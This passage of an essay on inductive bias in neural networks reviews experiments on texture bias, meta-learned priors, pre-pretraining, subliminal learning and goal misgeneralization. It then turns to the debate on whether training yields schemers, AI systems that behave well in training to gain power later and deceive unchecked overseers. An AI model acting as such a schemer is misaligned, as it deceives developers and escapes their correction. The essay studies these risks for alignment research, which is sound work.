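
### Functions that agree on the data

As the calculation of P_B showed, data can't change the odds between functions that give the same answers on every example. Retraining therefore changes the odds only between functions that give different answers on the new data. If two goals led to the same behaviour throughout training, retraining would leave the odds between them unchanged.

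A trained network follows this rule only approximately. Extra examples change the path of gradient descent, so they could shift the odds even between functions that give the same outputs on those examples. But this would be a side effect of the optimizer, and there is no reason to expect it to favour the function that the developers want.

For developers, this makes the choice of data more important than the quantity. Suppose the 100-bit and 1,000-bit rules disagree on only one example in a thousand. On those examples, the simple rule gives the right answer a probability of about one in a thousand, so the complex rule needs about 10 fewer bits to encode it. That averages 0.01 bit per example, so the learner needs 90,000 ordinary examples to make up the 900-bit difference between the rules and switch to the complex one. If developers can find or make examples on which the rules disagree, 90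 are enough, but they have to know which two rules are competing.

### Repairing texture bias

Such a repair is well documented in image recognition. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) studied convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and its surface texture both indicate what it is, so the labels don't force a network to use one rather than the other. Texture alone is often enough for a good guess. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70.0% of images, against 92.9% for ResNet-50, a standard network of the same family without that limit.

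Geirhos and colleagues tested which cue the networks used by making images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, which ResNet-50 labelled an Indian elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the object's shape but made its texture uninformative. On these images, the network limited to small patches reached only 10.0% accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%, and it classified the conflicting images by shape 81% of the time. The architecture was the same, so the shift toward shape came from the training data.

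The network trained only on repainted images got 60.2% of ordinary photographs right with its first guess, compared with 76.1% for the usual network. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised this to 76.7%.

Later researchers have questioned whether "texture" is the right name for what the networks preferred. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, a 2026 paper on this test, shows examples in which the supposed texture also contains outlines of the object it came from. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise the same problem and add that the texture has an advantage because it covers the background as well as the object. They removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces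 to destroy local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. The table gives the resulting accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

| | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% |
| EfficientNet | 24% | 89% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 76% | 95% |

By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 depended mainly on local shape. A modern training recipe greatly reduced this dependence without changing the architecture, which means that much of the dependence came from other parts of the learner. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, remained just as dependent, which suggests that architecture can still matter. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, was the closest to people.

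Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of image using a single basic recipe. The networks relied most on colour for medical images and were more sensitive to texture on aerial and satellite images. The same learner can acquire different preferences when different cues are useful in the training data.

A new network trained on ordinary photographs can still acquire the old preference for texture, because the repair did not change the learner. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard vision networks mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, although adding language guidance shifts them towards shape. Developers who want the repair to last have to keep the corrective data or the modified recipe in every later training run. Geirhos and colleagues could make such data because they already suspected that texture was the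 problem. Their repainted photographs would not correct a preference between two other cues that nobody had thought to separate.

### When the data contain the answer and the network misses it

Experiments with parity and similar functions show that a learner can keep following its bias even when there is enough data to justify a better rule. In these parity tasks, the correct output depends on only some of the input bits, and the learner has to find which ones.

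Paren built datasets with six such patterns, each on its own set of bits. Five were short, but each matched the label only 60% of the time. The sixth always matched but involved up to 14 bits, seven of which affected the result. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven bits from 14, so identifying the right choice takes fewer than 12 bits of information. Knowing the sixth pattern would save about 0.87 bits per example compared with the best use of the other five. An ideal compressor that already had parity rules among its hypotheses would therefore switch to the sixth pattern after about 14 examples.

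Paren's transformers trained for 100,000 steps of 256 examples each. They failed to learn the most complex versions of the strong pattern from a fixed set of 8,000 examples, and they still failed when every example was new, for a total of about 26 million. Plain layered networks also struggled with 8,000 examples. Their accuracy improved across the board when every example was new, while the transformers often got worse.

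Part of the problem was the speed of training. In a simpler test with a single, always reliable 18-bit pattern, a transformer was trained for 10,000 steps. With 8,000 training examples it reached 75.7% accuracy on new cases, but with 80,000 it stayed at chance even on its training examples. When Paren increased the steps in proportion to the data, the transformer with 80,000 examples learned the pattern perfectly. Longer training might therefore have prevented some of the failures with six patterns too. These were small models trained on artificial data, and Paren does not claim that large language models behave the same way.

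Peters and colleagues found that noise in the inputs is a different obstacle, because it makes a simpler rule look as good as the true one. In their experiments, they flipped input bits, so the learner sees only the corrupted string and has to average over all the originals that could have produced it. As a result, the best rule it can learn from these strings is usually less sensitive to single bits than the true rule.

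The researchers picked a true rule that was far more sensitive than this smoothed rule but predicted the labels of damaged strings almost as well. The transformers learned the smoothed rule, which gives wrong answers on undamaged strings. The researchers then added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, and at certain strengths of that term the transformers learned the true rule from the same kind of data. So the architecture could represent the true rule, but its bias toward low sensitivity had kept the transformers from learning it.

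The method worked only for a narrow range of strengths, and it failed on a function for which the smoothed rule was much better on damaged strings. More damaged strings would not have helped in either case, because the smoothed rule is the best possible predictor for them. Undamaged strings would have distinguished the two rules, which give different answers on some of them.

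## Can earlier training change how a network learns later?

Fine-tuning begins with trained weights, which affect what the network learns next. Two networks with the same architecture and optimizer can therefore have different inductive biases if one has already trained on other data. In some experiments, this inherited bias matters more than the architecture. It often fades as the network trains on new data. Developers who restart from new random weights discard it, unless the new data carry it over.

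### How weights carry a bias

Earlier training can reverse the order in which a network learns, even when the architecture, optimizer and new data are the same. In the linear network with a strong component (s = 4) and a weak one (s = 1), gradient flow from tiny starting weights learns the strong one first, bringing it to half its final strength at t = 1.9. If training on an earlier task has already raised the weak component to 0.1, it reaches half strength at t = 1.1, ahead of the strong one.

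Meta-learning produces such effects on purpose. It trains a network across many tasks to find starting weights from which new tasks are easy to learn. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025), used a version called Meta-SGD, which repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task at random and split its examples into a training part and a test part.
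2. Start from the shared weights θ and take a gradient step on the training part, which gives adapted weights θ′.
3. Measure the loss of θ′ on the test part.
4. Adjust θ, and a list of step sizes α, in the direction that would have made this loss lower.

In symbols, Meta-SGD looks for

min over θ and α of E[L_test(θ′)], where θ′ = θ − α ∘ ∇L_train(θ)

Here E is the average over tasks, ∇L_train(θ) lists the slope of the training loss for each weight, and ∘ multiplies each slope by its own entry in α. Meta-SGD searches for the starting weights and step sizes that give the lowest average error on new examples after a short period of learning. An entry in α can be large, close to zero or negative, so α determines how far each weight moves and in which direction. Meta-SGD therefore changes part of the optimizer as well as the starting weights.

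A model with a single weight shows how θ and α can act as a prior. Each task is to estimate an unknown number from one noisy measurement, and the model's output is θ. Across tasks, the true numbers have a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 3. With squared error, the best settings are θ = 10 and an α that moves the output a quarter of the way to the measurement. After a measurement of 14, the model's estimate is 11. If the numbers and the noise both follow bell curves, a Bayesian who knows those curves will arrive at the same estimate. θ is the centre of the prior, and α determines how far one measurement can move the estimate away from it.

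### Starting weights against architecture

Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 models to find out whether good starting weights can make up for the differences between architectures. They compared plain layered networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers on three kinds of task.

In the first, a network learned a concept such as "red and not striped" from labelled pictures of objects. The 16 possible objects each had four two-valued features. With five examples, networks starting from random weights reached 63.5% to 71.7% accuracy after 200 steps of AdamW, depending on the architecture. Meta-learned networks reached 82.3% to 85.8% after a single step. The gap between the best and worst architectures shrank from 8.2 points to 3.5. With 15 examples, the gap was 2.8 points for random weights and 0.9 for meta-learned ones.

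The second task was to tell apart 20 handwritten characters after seeing five examples of each. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The test characters came from alphabets that the networks had not seen in meta-training.

| Architecture | Random weights, 200 steps | Meta-learned on 30 alphabets | Meta-learned on 12 ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layered | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
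| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

After meta-training on all 30 alphabets, the transformer outperformed a convolutional network that started from random weights, even though convolutional networks are designed for images. But the architecture still mattered a great deal when the new tasks differed from the earlier ones. When meta-training covered only ancient alphabets, the transformer lost 34 points and the convolutional network lost 5.

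The third task shows the limits of an inherited bias more clearly. The networks had to learn from noisy examples to compute the remainder after division by an unknown number. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained an LSTM that read its inputs in binary on odd divisors below 40. Given 20 examples, it had a mean squared error of 0.07 on odd divisors and 1.00 on even ones. Its error on even divisors was still much lower than the 5.25 that LSTMs reached after ten steps from random weights. But giving the meta-learned LSTM examples of every number from 0 to 99 raised that error to 2.06. When the researchers meta-trained on divisors up to 20 and tested on 21 to 40, every architecture failed badly.

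They conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with the starting weights, except when the new tasks are very different from the old ones. The experiments don't fully separate the effects of architecture and starting weights, because the meta-learned networks also had their own step sizes while the others used ordinary AdamW. The networks were also very small by current standards.

The same approach works for language. Bencomo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by McCoy, Grant and colleagues in which a network with meta-learned weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples. The same architecture needed about 20,000 when it started from random weights. In work released in 2023 and published in 2025, McCoy and Griffiths chose the prior in advance. They took a Bayesian model of formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, and used meta-learning to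 distil its prior into a network's weights. The network could then learn linguistic patterns from a few examples. This method needs someone to write the prior down first, or at least to supply many tasks that follow it.

### Training on brackets before text

A simpler way to give a language model a bias is to train it briefly on artificial data before ordinary text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket closes later but different types may cross, as in ([)]. A model with a billion weights then needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same loss on text as a model trained without this phase. Random strings made the results worse, so the extra training steps alone don't explain the gain. Hu and colleagues attributed the gain to a bias towards the nested structure that brackets share with grammar.

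Later studies disagree about how robust the gain is. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), a replication in six European languages, found that it did not hold consistently across languages, model sizes and tokenizers. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that artificial data never beat ordinary text for the same amount of computing. They also reproduced a 5.4% gain from a different kind of artificial data, in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates a grid of cells. That gain disappeared when they used smaller random starting values for the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens), which helped as much as the earlier training had.

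When Stern and colleagues added the artificial data on top of the usual text, the data still helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those trained on a billion. The models forgot how to predict the artificial data once training on text began.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found more durable effects in larger models. Models with three billion weights that trained on brackets before training on 100 billion tokens of text scored 1.2 to 1.6 points higher on average across ten benchmarks. This doesn't directly contradict Stern and colleagues, who mainly measured how well models predict text. Yamaguchi and colleagues also kept the initialization rule fixed, so a better rule might have reduced their gains too.

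They doubt that the inherited bias has much to do with grammar. Of 12 combinations of model size and text, only one improved stably at judging which sentences are grammatical, whereas all 12 improved at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text. Matching brackets also requires finding a particular earlier position. Removing duplicates from a list, another artificial task, does not, and training on it first lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points. The damage was still present in the second half of a run on 21 billion tokens of text, although the artificial phase lasted only 500 steps and the text phase lasted 10,000.

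In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) traced an inherited bias to specific parts of a network. They trained small models on one body of text, replaced the vocabulary and token embeddings, and trained them again on English. After 10 million words of retraining, the models' perplexity (roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between) was up to 45% lower than that of models that started from random weights. Models first trained on Turkish had an advantage of up to 37%, so most of the benefit did not come from knowing English.

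The benefit came mainly from an induction circuit, which completes repeated patterns. After the sequence "a b c a b", the circuit predicts "c". One attention head marks each token with the token before it. A later head looks for a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there. Fittschen and colleagues copied the first layer and six heads of this kind into a model with otherwise random weights. This gave the model 79% of the full benefit after 30 million words. Copying the first layer with six randomly chosen heads gave 37%. A version of the circuit they wrote by hand gave the full benefit.

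After 300 million words the advantage had fallen to about 1%, because the models with random starting weights had formed their own induction circuits. Text contains a lot of repetition, so these models soon learned from the data what the earlier training had supplied. A bias could last much longer if the new data rarely contained evidence for or against it.

### A prior inside the prior

The induction circuit is a small procedure for learning from context. In 2020 Paul Christiano argued that training can install something much more general, a new prior. Very broad priors converge on the same predictions given enough data, but before then a better prior can predict more accurately than a poor one that contains it as a hypothesis.

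Christiano gives the example of a prior based on an inefficient programming language in which every character has to appear ten times. A 5,000-character program then takes 50,000 characters. A 1,000-character translator for an ordinary language would take 10,000, but the program that follows it would take only 5,000, for a total of 15,000. A prior that favours short programs will therefore favour using the translator. From then on, the ordinary language determines how the system generalizes, even though the outer prior has not changed.

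He thinks something similar can happen in neural networks, because they are also flexible enough to represent better ways of reasoning than the one built into their training. He expects the simplest good inner priors to be goal-directed, in the sense that the learned program is trying to predict well. This worries him for two reasons.

People can't check a model's answers to every question. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, which restates Christiano's case, a program that gives accurate answers therefore competes with one that gives whatever answers would look best to its overseers, and the second may well be simpler. This would put AI systems meant to help people with questions whose answers they can't check at a disadvantage against systems whose goals depend only on simpler questions.

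Christiano's other worry is deception. Many goals would give a program a reason to predict well during training, so the simplest good predictor might be pursuing a goal unrelated to prediction. It could then stop predicting well once nobody could check its answers. Christiano said it was unclear how serious either problem would be in practice.

The argument is theoretical, and the experiments support only part of it. Meta-learning experiments show that weights can hold a prior strong enough to outweigh much of the architecture's influence, but researchers trained the networks directly for that result. None of these studies found an inner prior with goals.

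Christiano proposed to deal with both worries by giving the system the right prior from the start. Suppose that developers have a set D of past forecasting questions with known outcomes, and want answers to a set D* of questions about the future. They search for a text Z of background assumptions, such as trends and rough estimates, that makes this total as large as possible:

log Prior(Z) + the sum over D of log P(y | x, Z)

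Here x is a question and y its outcome. People supply both terms by judging how plausible Z is and what they would predict for x if everything in Z were true. Networks that imitate these judgments would speed up the search. People then use the best Z to answer a random sample of the questions in D*, and a network learns to answer the rest in the same way. Because people extend the lessons of the past to new kinds of question, the network only has to answer questions like those they have already answered, where its own bias should do little harm.

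The main criticism is that the method may not compete with ordinary training. A network trained directly on D can pick up patterns that no readable text describes, so to match it, Z would have to contain roughly as much information as the network's weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Geoffrey Irving, who thinks that Z would probably end up being the weights. Christiano later came to a similar view. But people can't judge the plausibility of billions of numbers, so they would first need a way to interpret the network. Beth Barnes, who also worked on the idea, said that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work.

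### What a random restart discards

According to Premise 3, retraining on new data leaves the learner's preferences in place. Preferences from earlier training don't fit this premise neatly, because fine-tuning keeps them, at least until new data override them, while a random restart discards them. A fault in the weights is therefore less permanent than a fault in the learner, although removing it may take as much compute as training the original model.

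The same fault may come back, however, if the learner and the data still favour it. Fittschen and colleagues trained one randomly initialized network body three times, with different data orders, vocabularies and token embeddings. The three runs formed 12 induction heads in total, no two in the same position. The function returned each time, although no run reused another's trained weights. If Christiano is right about which inner priors are simplest, retraining from scratch on similar data could also produce another goal-directed inner prior.

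A model can also pick up a bias from another model when developers train it on that model's outputs, as they often do. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then removed any explicit references to the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the sequences. The student came to prefer owls too. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that this worked mainly when the teacher and student had the same starting weights.

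A short calculation shows why shared weights would help. Suppose that the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the table of slopes that records how each weight affects each output on the training inputs. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. With squared error, one gradient step of size η moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this step and Δ is

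Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which can't be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, learning to match the teacher's outputs moves the student at least partly in the direction that created the trait, unless the outputs are identical. If the student starts from unrelated weights, Δ need not have the same effect on it, so the argument no longer applies.

Researchers dispute how general the effect is. Blank and colleagues found that a single direction in the model's internal signals carries most of the trait, and that directions extracted from one model family were little use for predicting another family's number sequences. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. The effect also usually weakened or disappeared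 when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning after fine-tuning all the weights, and also between models with different starting weights. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference for the animal. The table gives the share of students that favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

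| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Sharing a full set of trained weights made the effect far stronger, but the effect also occurred without it. Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies, these still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in one model family and 5% to 36% in another.

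Most of these experiments used small models and tested preferences for a favourite animal, and every student had some pretraining. Students taken from very early in pretraining, at 2,000 steps, acquired almost nothing from fully trained teachers, while those taken at 4,000 steps could acquire the preference. A network retrained from scratch on an older model's outputs might therefore start to absorb that model's preferences only some way into training. Removing explicit mentions of a preference did not stop it from spreading, so developers would have to keep all of the older model's outputs out of the new data to rule this out.

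## Do these biases reach goals, values and decision theory?

Premise 4 is that the learner's bias also shapes an advanced system's goals and decision theory, which are more serious traits than a liking for owls that one model passes to another. Experiments with agents in simple games show that something besides the reward determines their goals. The case that the bias shapes larger traits, such as a disposition to deceive, is mainly theoretical. Tests of decision theory have so far compared only finished language models.

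### Goals that earn the same reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent gets rewards for the results of its actions instead of seeing the right answers. If two goals lead to the same actions throughout training, they earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which goal the agent acquires. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

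In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. This small difference may only mean that the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

No single goal, not even "run to the end", fully describes what the agent learned. It had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to predict reward at the wall.

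Langosco and colleagues conclude that the learner's inductive biases mostly determine whether an agent picks up a stand-in goal of this kind. This is a reasonable inference, since both goals earned full reward, but the experiments varied the data, not the learner. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin's position varied only within the last 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. An agent rewarded for reaching cheese in or near the top right corner of a maze was harder to correct. It kept heading for the corner unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large region in training.

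Changing the training objective can also reduce goal misgeneralization. Standard training maximizes average reward, so rare levels where two goals conflict have little influence. A minimax regret objective instead minimizes the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible reward on any level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that goal misgeneralization can persist under approximate training on average reward but not on minimax regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the ideal solution. These methods also choose which levels the agent trains on, so they change the training data as well as the learner.

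Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, kept the learner fixed and varied the agents' training history. Their agents moved through small mazes towards an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and copies of them then trained on a second object, which gave 96 more agents. The researchers put each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 trials.

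They then tested whether each agent's choices fitted a single list of scores, with

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings predicted the more common choice for the remaining quarter 89.73% of the time, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. The preferences also depended on the whole training history. Agents still favoured features of the first object after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, agents learned to value the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would. Reversing the two training stages could change the final preferences significantly.

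Shape generally had more influence than colour on these agents. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a maze where the reward was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, their agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Both groups trained agents on images with the same reinforcement-learning method, so a general bias towards shape or colour can't explain both results. The preference probably depends on the particular objects or on details of the networks.

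### Simplicity and scheming

These game agents could not hide their goals, but an advanced system might be able to. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. During training, a schemer may behave exactly like a system with the intended goal, so whether training produces a schemer or the intended system would depend on the inductive bias.

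Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) argues that this bias may well favour the schemer. Hubinger compares three kinds of model that all perform perfectly in training. The first has the developers' goal built in. The second has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. The third has some unrelated long-term goal, and behaves well only so that it can pursue that goal later. He treats each model as a combination of three parts, whose description lengths add up:

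K(model) ≈ K(world model) + K(planning procedure) + K(goal)

All three models need much the same world model and planning procedure, so the difference in their description length comes from the goal. The first model has to contain the developers' whole goal, however complicated it is. The second needs a reliable way to identify what they want, which is shorter but still hard to specify. The schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal, whose description doesn't get longer as the developers' goal gets more complicated. Hubinger also argues that there are many more possible schemers, because almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming. He thinks a bias towards speed works against schemers, because a schemer has to work out each time why good behaviour serves its real goal.

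This argument assumes that training finds much the same solution whatever path it takes. Hubinger leaned slightly towards that view, partly because Mingard and colleagues found a match between SGD and random sampling. He still expects scheming if the path does matter, because turning a short-term goal into a long-term one is a small change that would immediately improve performance in a model that already understood its training.

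Carlsmith doubts that the simplicity advantage is large. To imitate an honest and helpful model, a schemer has to understand honesty and helpfulness, so it must represent those concepts too. It can use fewer weights only for marking one concept as its goal. If a model has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one weight per bit, and assuming that the intended goal takes about an average number of bits to mark, the schemer needs at most 50 fewer weights out of perhaps a trillion.

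How much 50 bits matters depends on how training favours simplicity. Carlsmith finds one explanation most convincing, that a simpler algorithm frees weights for other uses, and on that account 50 weights in a trillion would hardly matter. But under a prior over functions that halves the probability for each extra bit, 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of about 10^15. No one has measured such a prior for systems with goals, and the schemer's extra reasoning may also take bits to specify.

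Carlsmith also points out that if simplicity alone determined a system's goals, one trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen, provided that was the simplest long-term goal. He is sceptical of such predictions, and he thinks the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. He still put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model of somewhat more than human ability, trained with standard methods and aware of its situation, mainly because a wide variety of goals could lead to scheming.

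### The dispute over counting goals

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

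19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these solutions give wrong answers to almost all the other problems, yet the network did well on new ones. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer how often training finds bad solutions from how many exist. A count is informative only if the solutions are about equally likely, and Belrose and Pope see no reason to assume this for goals.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) adds that "equally likely" can be ambiguous, using Bertrand's paradox as an example. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line between two points on a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the line's two ends are random, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the circle. A "random goal" is just as poorly defined until someone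 describes the process that produces goals.

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and others argued for counting weight settings instead of functions. They said that more settings compute a simple function than a complex one. On their view, this count therefore predicts that networks will generalize, and the comparison with addition fails. One commenter described counting and simplicity as two aspects of the same thing.

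This reply preserves the method, but the conclusion then depends on the actual prior over goals, which nobody knows. Another commenter cited CoinRun as a reason for optimism. The agent learned to seek the coin, even though astronomically many strange goals would also have fitted the 2% of levels with randomly placed coins. The first commenter had already explained why such cases may not carry over. A CoinRun agent can't scheme, so most wrong goals show up in its behaviour. An agent that can plan a deception could behave perfectly in training with almost any goal.

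The success of networks on new problems shows that training favours functions that continue the patterns in the data. A schemer would also continue them until it had an opportunity to do something else, so this success doesn't show whether the biases reach a network's goals either.

A reader of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any natural description of the possibilities. The author answered that only a tiny share of the possible DNA sequences for a creature as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. A strong enough selection process can make a rare trait common, so whether training produces friendly goals depends on what it selects for.

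### From small functions to large traits

Belrose and Pope think the known biases make scheming less likely, and put its probability at 0.1% or less. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. They also describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning.

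Neither point is decisive. A language model has to respond to small changes, since one "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Training produces this sensitivity where fitting the data requires it. Models that write out their reasoning can also chain many more steps than a single pass through the network allows.

The argument for expecting scheming has a similar gap. A short English description, such as "maximize hydrogen", doesn't make a goal likely for a network, since parity is also short to describe and networks are unlikely to learn it. The measured biases act on patterns of input and output. A trait such as scheming would have to emerge from many such patterns, and no experiment has traced the connection.

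Belrose and Pope also question whether networks contain separate goals. They regard goals as a way of describing patterns in behaviour that come from many learned habits. The CoinRun agent fits this view because its actor and critic had learned different things. Brown and Young's scores show that a description based on preferences can still predict choices well, at least in a maze.

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on the data. They argue that patterns in the data shape the structures that form inside a network, and that these structures determine how it behaves in new situations. Two networks with different internal structures can perform equally well in training, so ordinary tests can't show that a system is safe.

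They draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many weight settings give the same outputs. Let Z be proportional to the posterior probability of the weights around a particular solution. After n examples,

−log Z ≈ n × ℓ + λ × log n

where ℓ is the solution's average loss, and λ measures its complexity. λ is low if many nearby weight settings work almost as well. Suppose a simple but harmful solution has a loss 0.001 higher than the intended one, and a λ that is lower by 10. The harmful solution is more probable until 0.001n exceeds 10 log n, which happens at about 117,000 examples.

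If the two losses are equal, more data makes the simpler solution even more probable. More data doesn't change the odds between functions that fit it exactly, but the formula also includes weight settings that nearly fit, and extra data rules out more of these around a complex solution than around a simple one.

The formula describes Bayesian sampling, and SGD may behave differently. But it shows how a learner's bias could lead to a harmful goal even when the data slightly favour the intended one. The learner alone wouldn't determine the outcome, because λ also depends on the data, and different data can change which solution counts as simple.

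### Evidence on decision theory

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates it. An agent will receive box 1 in any case and can also take box 2, which contains a small sum. A highly accurate predictor has already put a large sum in box 1 if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave box 2. Taking both boxes is a strong sign that box 1 is empty, but the choice can't change what is inside.

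Evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about the rest of the world, recommends taking only box 1, while causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. The two theories agree on most everyday choices, so ordinary training data may do little to distinguish them. The learner's bias could therefore plausibly affect which theory it learns. Yudkowsky argues that an agent would tend to keep whichever theory it had.

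*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a related problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers told each model how similar its partner was to it, from 0% to 100%. A very similar partner resembles Newcomb's predictor, because the partner's choice will probably match the model's own.

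Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. An evidential reasoner might expect its partner to make the same choice as it does with probability b, and otherwise to defect. Cooperating is then worth 3b and defecting is worth 1, so it should cooperate when b is above 1/3. If it instead expects a partner who doesn't match its choice to do the opposite, the threshold rises to 5/7, or about 71%. A causal reasoner defects whatever the value of b.

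The nine models behaved in several different ways:

| Model | Similarity not mentioned | Similarity rising from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Defects | Switches sharply to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Defects | Moves gradually to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Moves to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never above that level |
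| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both | Mixes both, with a slow rise in cooperation |

The six models that ended at full cooperation reached it at scores between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning often included the idea that similar players will choose alike, and some calculated expected values much as above. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker even at a score of 100%.

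The models seem to share the general transformer design, though some of their developers publish few details. At 100% similarity, six always cooperated and two always defected, so this design doesn't determine the answer. Data and later training are likely causes of the difference, but the models also differ in size, optimizer and the details of their architecture. The agreement among the six is also hard to interpret, because their developers probably trained them on much of the same text.

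It is also unclear whether these choices express a settled decision theory. Some models cooperated less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Three cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise.

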